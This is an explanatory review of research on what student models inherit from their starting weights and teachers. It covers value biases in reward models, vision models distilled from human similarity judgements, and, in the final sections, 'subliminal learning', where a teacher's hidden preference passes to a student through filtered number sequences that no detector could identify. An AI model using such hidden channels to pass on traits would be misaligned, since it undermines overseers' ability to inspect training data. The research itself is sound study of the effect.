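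The difference between the groups is also relative, because both averaged more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The shared preference for communion words could come from the raters, or from the text that both starting models learned from.

The leaderboard comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the developers used different data and methods and the models differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

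### The difference between two models as a reward

If the split comes from the starting models, it should show up before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same split, including the reversal for "worst", in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before Google or Meta trained these models to act as assistants.

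They also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward, by solving the formula for the ideal policy, π(y) ∝ π₀(y)e^(r(y)/k), for r:

r(y) = k log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

This is essentially the score that DPO uses, but it also works for two models that were trained separately, as long as both give every answer a nonzero probability. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

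Here is an example with made-up probabilities, k = 1 and the constant left out:

| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom | 10% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Fragment of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | almost 0 |

The plain log-ratio ranks the code fragment first, although neither model would give it as an answer. The researchers therefore multiply each log-ratio by the answer's average probability in the two models. For "Freedom", the product is 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48.

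With the real probabilities, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, with a weighted score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second from last, at −0.39, just above the asterisks that mark bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The rest of the list is less consistent. "Friend", for instance, ranked sixth on the Llama side, although friendship belongs to communion.

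A reward calculated this way may not predict how an ordinary reward model behaves. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that scores taken from a language model's probabilities generalise worse than scores from a dedicated layer, even when both kinds of model train on the same data. The formula is best seen as a description of how the two starting models differ.

### Training on identical choices

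For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both models went through the same preference pairs twice, with the same settings. The researchers used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

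On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. Llama came to give higher scores to words like "families" and "marriages", and Gemma to words like "choice". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and was still there at the end.

Larger samples left a smaller gap, while the choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between these two starting models. Two further comparisons suggest that this number is not a general rule:

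| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma, same settings | 13,000 to 106,000 | Smaller with more data |
| Llama and Qwen, same settings | 13,000 to 106,000 | Still present at the largest size |
| Public models built on Llama and Gemma | More than 630,000 | Large |

Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. On the Skywork data, its gap with the others did not narrow and may have widened. The public models in the last row were trained with a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text. That method may also have preserved the starting model's values, so these models are weak evidence about how much ordinary training can change.

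The starting model can affect a student's scores because real training data leave many of them undetermined, although in theory the best fit to raters' choices is the same whatever weights the student began with. Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers to users' requests, so they probably contain little evidence about whether raters consider love greater than freedom. In such cases, the student's existing associations can determine the score. This would explain why more data helped, though the study didn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by adding a few thousand comparisons of one-word answers about values and seeing whether the gap closes sooner.

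The training method may also have made the effect more durable. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Updating all the weights might have removed more of the starting model's preferences.

The runs are strong evidence that the starting model can affect a reward model's values, because the preference data and settings were the same. They are much weaker evidence about how large or lasting the effect usually is, because the models were small, the main comparison covers two families, the paper reports no repeats with different random seeds, and the results during training come from a single question. Christian and colleagues cite the 2025 study's search for longer high-scoring answers as a sign that the pattern extends beyond single words. But that search began with a Gemma-based reward model and included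 no comparison with Llama, so it provides little evidence about whether the gap between the two families persists in longer answers.

They also did not train a chatbot on these rewards. The formula for the ideal policy suggests that the effect could compound if the chatbot and its reward model share a starting model. Suppose a Gemma chatbot answers "love" twice as often as "freedom", and a Gemma-based reward model scores "love" 0.1 points higher. With k = 0.1, training multiplies this ratio by e, or about 2.7, raising it from 2 to 5.4. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not correct the part of this preference that comes from the reward model.

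### How far later training can move a model

Other experiments have found similar effects with different traits. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots situations like having to comment on a friend's bad cake. From the phrases the chatbots chose, the researchers estimated how much weight each one gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have a particular balance of the two. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two feedback datasets, using DPO and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

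As expected, both models put more weight on information when trained on a dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions than when trained on one that emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever dataset and method were used. The one exception to this lasting difference came under PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset ended with a similar balance between appearing informative and appearing kind. All four used the same reward model, so a shared reward may be able to make different starting models more alike on some traits.

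Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The random seed made a small difference, which is some reassurance about Christian and colleagues' results, since they apparently did not repeat their runs.

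Later training can still greatly change a model's values. A 2026 LessWrong post, *where do llm values come from*, ranked 265 values in Olmo 3, an open model, at each stage of its training. The rankings changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and much less during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Many of the changes reflected how readily the model refused requests. Two models can both change a lot and remain different from each other, so this is consistent with the other results.

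### Whose opinions reward models reward

Raters' backgrounds are another possible source of a reward model's values. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, and measured how close the percentages were to each group's answers.

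The seven models largely matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Asking a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed the match and often made it worse.

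The starting models were probably all trained on similar web text, which could produce the agreement with the best-matched groups even if the raters did not share those groups' views. The seven reward models differ in their starting models, preference data and size, and Elle did not train new ones to separate these influences, so the demographic gaps can't be attributed to either the raters or the starting models.

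Some of the gaps may not reflect opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave surveys to 43 language models and shuffled the order of the answers. The models tended to spread their probability fairly evenly over the options, so they seemed to best represent the groups with the most evenly divided answers. This held for the Pew surveys that Elle later used. Among income groups, the poorest had the most evenly divided answers, and Elle's reward models also matched people earning under $30,000 unusually well.

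Suppose a reward model gives two options equal scores, which softmax turns into 50% each. One group splits 55 to 45 on the question and another splits 80 to 20. The measure gives a match of 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, although the model has no preference.

Converting scores to percentages adds another problem, because dividing all of a reward model's scores by ten makes the percentages much more even without changing its ranking of answers. Reward models use very different scales, which could help explain why the overall match varied so much between them (from 0.73 to 0.93 on a second dataset, PRISM). Elle did not test either explanation.

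PRISM could support a better experiment because it contains people's feedback on chatbots along with their age, education, religion and other details. Researchers could train the same starting model on different groups' choices to show the raters' influence, then train different starting models on one group's choices. Comparing each result with a model that scores all options equally would show how much of the match comes from evenly divided answers.

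### Tracing a bias in a content encoder

The same problem arises for any content model that starts with a pretrained encoder. A bias in the student is not by itself evidence of a bias in the behaviour the student was trained on. For instance, two recommenders trained on the same plays could treat a new recording by a soprano differently if one started from MERT, which links classical music with male singers, and the other from an encoder with the opposite association.

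In a more troubling example, Christian and colleagues (2025) compared the ten reward models with the choices of visitors to EloEverything, a website where people pick the better of two things. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that harmlessness training is responsible, because mentions of minority groups often appear in answers that raters reject. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the starting models already ranked the phrase low.

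They also found that reward models often gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words were. Here they suspect the starting model is the cause, since language models learn to predict common words. But raters might also prefer familiar wording, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

Christian and colleagues' training runs kept the behavioural data fixed and changed the encoder, which shows what the encoder contributes. But a bias that appears with every encoder could still come from web text they all learned from. Testing whether a bias is inherited from behaviour requires the opposite comparison, training the same encoder on different behavioural targets. An online shop could train one copy of its content model on ordinary clicks and another on clicks from pages where it displayed products at random. A difference between the two would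 show the effect of the shop's usual choice of what to display.

The 100,000 preference pairs don't indicate how much data such a shop needs, because a behavioural embedding supplies a hundred or more numbers per product, while a preference pair supplies only one choice. The encoder's influence is probably greatest for products unlike those in the click record, where the student has had the least chance to learn something different. These are often the cold items the shop built the content model to handle, so a bias test that includes only familiar kinds of product could miss much of the encoder's effect.

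## Human similarity judgements distilled into vision models

Most of the biases described so far reached a content model by accident, but Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues passed on human judgement deliberately in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They trained vision models, which turn images into vectors, to judge the similarity of images as people do. They also trained students of a teacher that had not learned from these judgements, and comparing the students gives unusually clear evidence of what they inherited from people.

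The judgements come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

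### Turning similarities into a choice

Picking the odd one out amounts to picking the most similar pair. Let S be the dot product of two images' vectors. For images i, j and k, the probability that a model picks k is

P(k) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Here is the fox example with made-up numbers:

| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity before training | Probability before | Target | Similarity after | Probability after |
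| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starfish | Fox and cat | 1.0 | 23% | 80% | 3.0 | 82% |
| Cat | Fox and starfish | 2.0 | 63% | 10% | 1.0 | 11% |
| Fox | Starfish and cat | 0.5 | 14% | 10% | 0.5 | 7% |

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the target probability and q is the model's. In this example it falls from 0.78 to 0.01.

The target's 80% for starfish keeps some of people's uncertainty. If the target were one person's choice, it would be 100% starfish, and training could always reduce the loss by pushing the similarities further apart. With the 80% target, the loss reaches zero once the similarity of fox and cat exceeds each of the other two similarities by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1.

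But each recorded response is a single choice, so Muttenthaler and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities. They used a method called VICE, which learns a vector for each object from the choices alone, without the pictures, so its vectors are behavioural embeddings. VICE learns a mean and a variance for every number in a vector. The researchers drew 50 random sets of vectors from these distributions, calculated the choice probabilities for each set and averaged them. The "human uncertainty" in the target is therefore a model's estimate, not a count of how many people disagreed.

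### From people to teacher to students

The choices come from a dataset that Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. It contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, but these cover only 1,854 images, which is too few to train a large vision model on directly. In the preprint of their paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report training two models directly on the choices. In almost every setting, the models became worse at classifying photographs from a single example per category. The models also agreed less with the THINGS choices than models trained with the three-step method the researchers adopted instead.

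The first step is to build a teacher. The researchers took SigLIP, a vision model trained on pairs of images and text, froze its weights and learned a transformation of its vectors:

x′ = Wx + b

SigLIP's vectors have 1,152 numbers, so W has more than 1.3 million entries and could easily overfit 1,854 images. To prevent this, training adds the penalty

λ‖W − wI‖²

where w is the average of the entries on W's diagonal and I is the identity matrix. If W equals wI, it stretches every vector by the same factor and changes nothing about which images lie close together. The penalty therefore discourages the teacher from rearranging its neighbourhoods more than the human choices require. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by people's disagreement with one another.

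Next, the teacher labelled 10 million triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million. The researchers had sorted the photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's vectors, and they drew two images of each triplet from one cluster and the third from another. The resulting dataset, which they call AligNet, uses the teacher's probabilities as labels and contains no human judgements.

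Finally, they trained the students to match those probabilities. The students were existing vision models, and a second penalty stops them from forgetting what they knew:

λ‖θ* − θ‖²

Here θ* stands for the student's original weights and θ for its new ones. A weight can move only if the improvement in the match with the teacher exceeds the penalty for moving it.

### What the human judgements added

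Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people to test the students on new judgements. The table gives the average agreement with people for seven students, calculated from the figures in the preprint. The "unaligned teacher" is SigLIP without the transformation learned from human choices.

| Images in the triplet | Original models | Students of unaligned teacher | Students of aligned teacher | Agreement among people |
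| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different categories (coarse) | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| All from one category (fine) | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

On coarse triplets, agreement rose by 23 points, about 13 of which came from the human judgements. On fine triplets, it rose by 9 points, only 3 of which came from the judgements. The rest came from SigLIP and the training procedure.

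This is close to an ideal test of inheritance, because both sets of students had the same starting weights, photographs and loss. The triplets apparently differed, since each teacher's clusters were based on its own vectors, but that difference also comes from the human judgements.

In two rows, the aligned students agree with people more than people agree with each other. This doesn't make the students better judges of similarity, because the test counts the majority's choice as correct, and a model that always predicted the majority would score higher than anyone who sometimes dissents.

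Copying a teacher can also make a good student model worse. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, originally matched human judgements on 57.4% of coarse triplets. The unaligned teacher matched only 50.2%, and DINOv2 fell to 49.4% after learning from it.

Training on the aligned teacher's labels made the students much more alike. Their agreement on coarse triplets went from 35–57% before training to 66–69% afterwards. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma often stayed further apart, but the vision students had far more data and were trained on labels for exactly what the test measured.

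The aligned students also matched human uncertainty better than the original models did. People tend to take longer over difficult triplets, so the researchers compared response times with the entropy of each model's three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse triplets, the correlation was at most 0.18 for the original models and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the aligned students. Students of the unaligned teacher did worse than the aligned students on every kind of triplet. Response time is only a rough measure of uncertainty, since its correlation with disagreement among participants was 0.33 on the coarse triplets.

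In another check, Muttenthaler and colleagues took an aligned and an unaligned student with the same starting weights and found 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single category, on which the two students disagreed most. When 49 people rated how similar the two photographs in each pair were, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned student's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned student's. However, the researchers had told the raters to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the aligned student because it had learned to do so.

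### Which tasks benefit

Aligning a vision model with human judgements might also make it more useful. In one test, models learned new categories from a single labelled photograph of each. The aligned students beat the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons across four models and ten datasets. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gain came from the teacher and the distillation method, because students of the unaligned teacher improved too. The aligned students beat the unaligned teacher's students in 80 of 110 comparisons, but the advantage was small.

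A second set of tests measured performance under distribution shift, when test images differ systematically from training images. For example, a model might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on all four benchmarks, as did SigLIP itself when the researchers trained it on the labels it had helped to produce. Some students overtook SigLIP on one benchmark. The researchers see these results as a sign that the human judgements matter more here than the teacher.

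That is plausible, since the judgements encourage a model to place all dogs near each other. But the choice of triplets could also explain some of the improvement. In the single-photograph test, students trained on randomly drawn triplets did substantially worse than those trained on triplets drawn from clusters. Running the distribution-shift tests on students of the unaligned teacher would help separate the two explanations.

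A randomly initialised model trained only on AligNet did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the distribution-shift benchmarks. But when it classified ImageNet photographs from one example per category, its accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. This suggests that the teacher's labels convey broad categories well, but that the student needs pretraining to make many finer distinctions.

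Alignment raised accuracy by one or two points on average on blurred or noisy photographs and on artistic renditions of objects, but it made the SigLIP students slightly worse.

Training on human judgements can do more harm when people judge a different kind of similarity. The NIGHTS dataset contains 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images with roughly the same content but differences in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. For each triplet, people chose which of two images looked more like the third. Fine-tuning vision models on these choices reduced their errors at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons and improved their depth estimates in 27 of 36. It mostly made them worse at classifying natural photographs, perhaps because images that look alike can belong to different categories. Performance at finding matching clothes peaked early in training and then declined.

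Fine-tuning on THINGS choices in the same way made models worse at counting and finding clothes. This is consistent with the task, since someone deciding whether a football belongs with an aeroplane or an elephant has little reason to notice how many footballs there are. A model can therefore lose that information and still match people's choices.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that vision models that agree more with people's judgements about broad categories tend to have features that people find easier to interpret. Agreement about fine visual detail shows no such link. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't establish that training on human judgements would make a model easier to interpret.

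### Whose judgements, and of what

Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk made the THINGS choices. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that 6,619 were women and 4,400 were men, and that most of the others did not report their sex. Those who gave their age were 37 on average. The Levels participants were also online workers, aged 18 to 50 and fluent in English. If both groups share a habit that other people lack, a student model that learns it will simply look better aligned.

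Nobody appears to have published a test of these student models for cultural or demographic bias. Muttenthaler and colleagues list variation between individuals and cultures among their study's limitations. They also point out that human judgement has flaws, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable.

Soft targets don't solve this problem, because they record how participants split but not who gave each answer. Suppose 80% of participants group a cow with a chicken because both are animals, and 20% group it with grass because cows eat grass. Even if the minority all came from one country, the student model would learn only that the answer is somewhat uncertain, and would still give the majority's answer to everyone.

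The choice of objects also affects what the students learn. On older datasets of similarity ratings, alignment improved agreement with people about animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture. The researchers suspect that THINGS has fewer objects of those kinds. It also has only one picture of each object, so people's choices can't fully separate what they think of cats from what they think of one photograph of a cat.

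A cultural bias in a student could come from SigLIP rather than from the participants. SigLIP learned from captions as well as images, and may have its own associations with, for example, weddings or houses in different countries. To help trace such a bias, researchers could show the three versions of each student wedding photographs from many countries and check which photographs each version represents as unlike the rest. A pattern that appeared only after training with the unaligned teacher would suggest that the bias came from SigLIP, while one that appeared only with the aligned teacher would probably have come from the human judgements.

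### Asking people and recording what they do

An odd-one-out choice is less open to influence from popularity and past exposure than a click is. In THINGS, the three images in each triplet were chosen at random, so each object appeared in about 7,600 triplets, however famous or obscure it was. A shop tends to show its best-sellers more often, so popularity influences vectors built from clicks.

Missing data are also less of a problem than in click data. THINGS has answers for at most 0.4% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 images, but the missing triplets are a random sample, so whether a triplet is missing doesn't depend on the objects in it. A missing click is ambiguous, whereas participants in the odd-one-out task see all three options and have to choose one.

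What people already know can still affect their judgements when an experiment controls what they see. Well-known artists kept a small advantage in Stoikov and Wen's app even though users couldn't choose the clips. A participant in the odd-one-out task may likewise judge a familiar animal by what it is and an unfamiliar one by its colour.

Someone who picks the starfish is also directly answering the researchers' question about similarity, so the choice is less of a proxy than a click is. Paid participants may answer carelessly, but that is fairly easy to detect. For Levels, the researchers excluded 19 of 508 recruits for failing easy test triplets and another 9 for often not answering in time.

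The main disadvantage of similarity judgements is that there are far fewer of them than clicks and likes, which large platforms collect by the billion without paying people to produce them. The 4.7 million choices in THINGS could be extended to 10 million labelled triplets of new photographs only by using SigLIP to predict the answers. For objects unlike any in THINGS, those predictions probably depend more on the images and captions SigLIP was trained on than on the participants' choices.

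## Traits that pass to a student without being in its target

The vision students took on human judgements because their training target contained them. Students can also pick up traits of a teacher that are hard or impossible to find in the target, so developers cannot rule out an inherited bias just by checking the target for it. Experiments with image classifiers gave early examples, and later experiments with language models gave much stranger ones.

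### Image classifiers that share their teacher's weaknesses

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared a teacher network that recognises objects in photographs with two kinds of student. An independent student learned only from the correct labels. Distilled students had the same architecture as the independent student but also learned to match the teacher's class probabilities, its activations at a middle layer, or its final features through a contrastive loss.

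In one experiment, the teacher trained on photographs with randomly altered colours, while the students received only normal ones. The researchers then recoloured 50,000 test photographs and counted how often each network gave the same answer before and after. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time. In another experiment, they altered photographs very slightly so that the teacher misclassified them, then tested the students on them.

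| | Independent student | Copies class probabilities | Copies a middle layer | Contrastive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer after a colour change | 71.3% | 82.1% | 72.2% | 79.5% |
| The same test, with a teacher that had no colour training | 71.3% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| Fooled by images built to fool the teacher | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The student that copied class probabilities closed about half of the gap to the teacher on colour changes, without training on any recoloured photographs. Most of that gain disappeared when the teacher had no colour training, so the student must have inherited it from the teacher. To check whether distillation simply makes students easier to fool, the researchers took a different pair of networks and tested them on images built to fool an unrelated network. These images fooled the distilled students about as often as the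 independent one (71% against 69%).

In a fairness test from the same study, Ojha and colleagues trained networks to classify faces by gender, using FairFace, a dataset that sorts faces into seven racial groups. The teacher trained on 24,000 faces, with 4,000 from each of six groups and none from the group the paper calls Race 3. The student trained on 3,850 faces, with 2,000 from Race 3 and between 0 and 800 from each other group. The researchers chose this mix so that a student trained on these faces without the teacher would be about equally accurate for every group, and it was. The teacher was more accurate overall but did relatively badly on Race 3. Copying its class probabilities made the student more accurate overall, but Race 3 gained less, so the student's accuracy was no longer even across groups.

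The student probably inherited this bias, but the bias was visible in its training targets. More than half of the student's training faces came from Race 3, and the target for each included the teacher's class probabilities. A developer could have found the teacher's mistakes by comparing those probabilities with the correct labels. The experiment also lacks a control with a teacher trained on all seven groups, which matters because any good teacher might help least with the group that already dominated the student's data.

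### Reconstructing the teacher's decision boundary

Ojha and colleagues explain these results in terms of the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier switches from one answer to another. A label shows only which side of the boundary an example is on. The teacher's probabilities also show roughly how far the example is from the boundary, which narrows down where the boundary can be.

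A student can recover a simple linear classifier completely from the classifier's scores. Suppose the teacher scores an example with two features as 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its scores at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1, 3 and 0. Only the teacher's own linear formula gives all three scores, whereas many different lines would fit the three yes-or-no labels. A student that matches the scores therefore also gives the teacher's score of 4 at (5, 7), far from its training examples. In general, recovering a linear teacher with m features takes m + 1 suitable examples.

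Deep networks have no such guarantee, so the researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits. The teacher trained on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students trained only on grey ones. Copying the teacher's class probabilities raised accuracy on coloured digits from 72.9% to 91.8%, and the overlap between the student's decisions and the teacher's from 0.42 to 0.67. These results fit the explanation but don't test it separately, because a student that classifies coloured digits correctly will automatically agree with an accurate teacher.

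Transfer was weak when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image for local patterns. Under a stronger colour change, a transformer teacher raised the student's agreement from 60.8% to at most 62.5%, while a convolutional teacher raised it to 75.3%. Images built to fool a transformer fooled its students about as often as an independent network. The researchers suspect that current distillation methods cannot overcome the differences in how the two designs process images.

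### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. When asked about its favourite animal, the second copy named owls much more often than before. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

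Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and a preference for cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions chose them in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher chose them in 91.1%. Both students had the same starting weights and training procedure, so the preference came from the teacher.

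The numbers must contain some trace of the preference, since otherwise the two students could not have turned out differently. So the trait is statistically present in the target, but nobody has been able to identify it by reading the numbers. Other language models that Cloud and colleagues tried as detectors also failed to find it.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of this situation, in which the teacher and the student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs.

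Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output, on the student's training inputs, changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

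s = c JᵀJΔ

where c is a positive constant. The dot product of the two changes is

Δ · s = c‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's change affected the outputs the student copies. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

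For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its public output is a + b and its hidden output is a. Training the teacher on the hidden output raises a to 1, which also raises the public output to 1. The student copies only the public output. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises both to 0.5. The student's public output now matches the teacher's, and its hidden output has risen to 0.5 although its training never involved that output.

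The argument no longer works for a student with different starting weights, because that student differs from the teacher in ways unrelated to the trait. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether it lasts beyond the first step. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a condition for longer training: the total push towards the trait must exceed all the other influences on it combined.

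### Recognising digits after training on noise

A small experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes much closer to the theorem's conditions than the language models do. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated it 100 times. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the spare outputs also change because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. On average, the student then recognised 55.3% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

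In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights but only 9.5% with different ones. Accuracy was still 73.1% when they froze the output layer and trained only the inner layers, but it fell to chance when they froze the inner layers.

Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's mechanism continues after the first step. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the spare outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two agreed slightly at 78% of the steps but were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. They then removed this small shared part from every update. Digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that a tiny but persistent agreement caused the learning. Removing the shared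 part usually isn't a practical defence, because it requires examples of the trait one wants to block.

Spare outputs on random noise pass on traits unusually well, and ordinary outputs seem to pass on much less. Zhang and Chen trained a network to recognise both digits and clothes. They trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. All the networks shared the same starting weights. A network with only four hidden units picked up 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, with a standard error of 16 points. Wider networks picked up less, and small convolutional networks picked up almost none. But a simulated quantum network, the paper's main subject, picked up 95%.

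### The dispute over adapters and prompts

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect in language models is fragile. LoRA is low-rank adaptation, the method Christian and colleagues used for their reward models. It adds a product BA to each weight matrix, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change to the matrix can have.

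Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they updated all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The table shows how often a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves after fine-tuning with Qwen's default prompt. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

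| Prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default Qwen prompt, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| The same prompt with ChatGPT and OpenAI as the names | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| Empty prompt | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

With the other two prompts, the figures barely change with rank, so most of their excess over 8.9% may come from the prompts rather than the teacher.

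The effect seems to depend mainly on training and testing having some text in common. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared. For owls at rank 32, moving the default prompt from the system prompt into the user's message during the test raised the effect from 16.1% to 51.8%. This dependence limits the effect less than it might seem to, because many chatbots always run with the same standing instruction.

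The finding about rank has held up less well. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate (the size of each training step) for all their ranks, although small adapters may need larger steps. When *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites follow-up work by Feng in which separate tuning and enough data also removed the peak at middle ranks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 number sequences showed nearly as strong a preference at rank 256 as at rank 8.

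Updating all the weights weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained students this way on 10,000 examples. The students picked up none of the preference with AdamW, the usual optimiser, at any of eight learning rates, but they picked up some of it with plain gradient descent. The paper also cites Feng for a positive result with far more data. Subliminal learning therefore seems to be stronger with adapters, but calling it an artifact of them goes too far.

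### Whether the language models fit the theorem

The digit experiment uses no adapters, so LoRA can't explain subliminal learning in general. The theorem is about a step that can change every weight, so full fine-tuning should match it more closely than LoRA does. Yet language models show the least transfer under full fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be tiny, but it does make the theorem a poor guide to how strong the effect will be.

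In the digit experiment, the student copies the teacher's exact outputs, but a language model student usually receives only the numbers the teacher wrote, which are a random sample from its probabilities. In most of the language model experiments, the teacher also got its preference from a prompt, so its weights never changed and there is no Δ for the student to follow.

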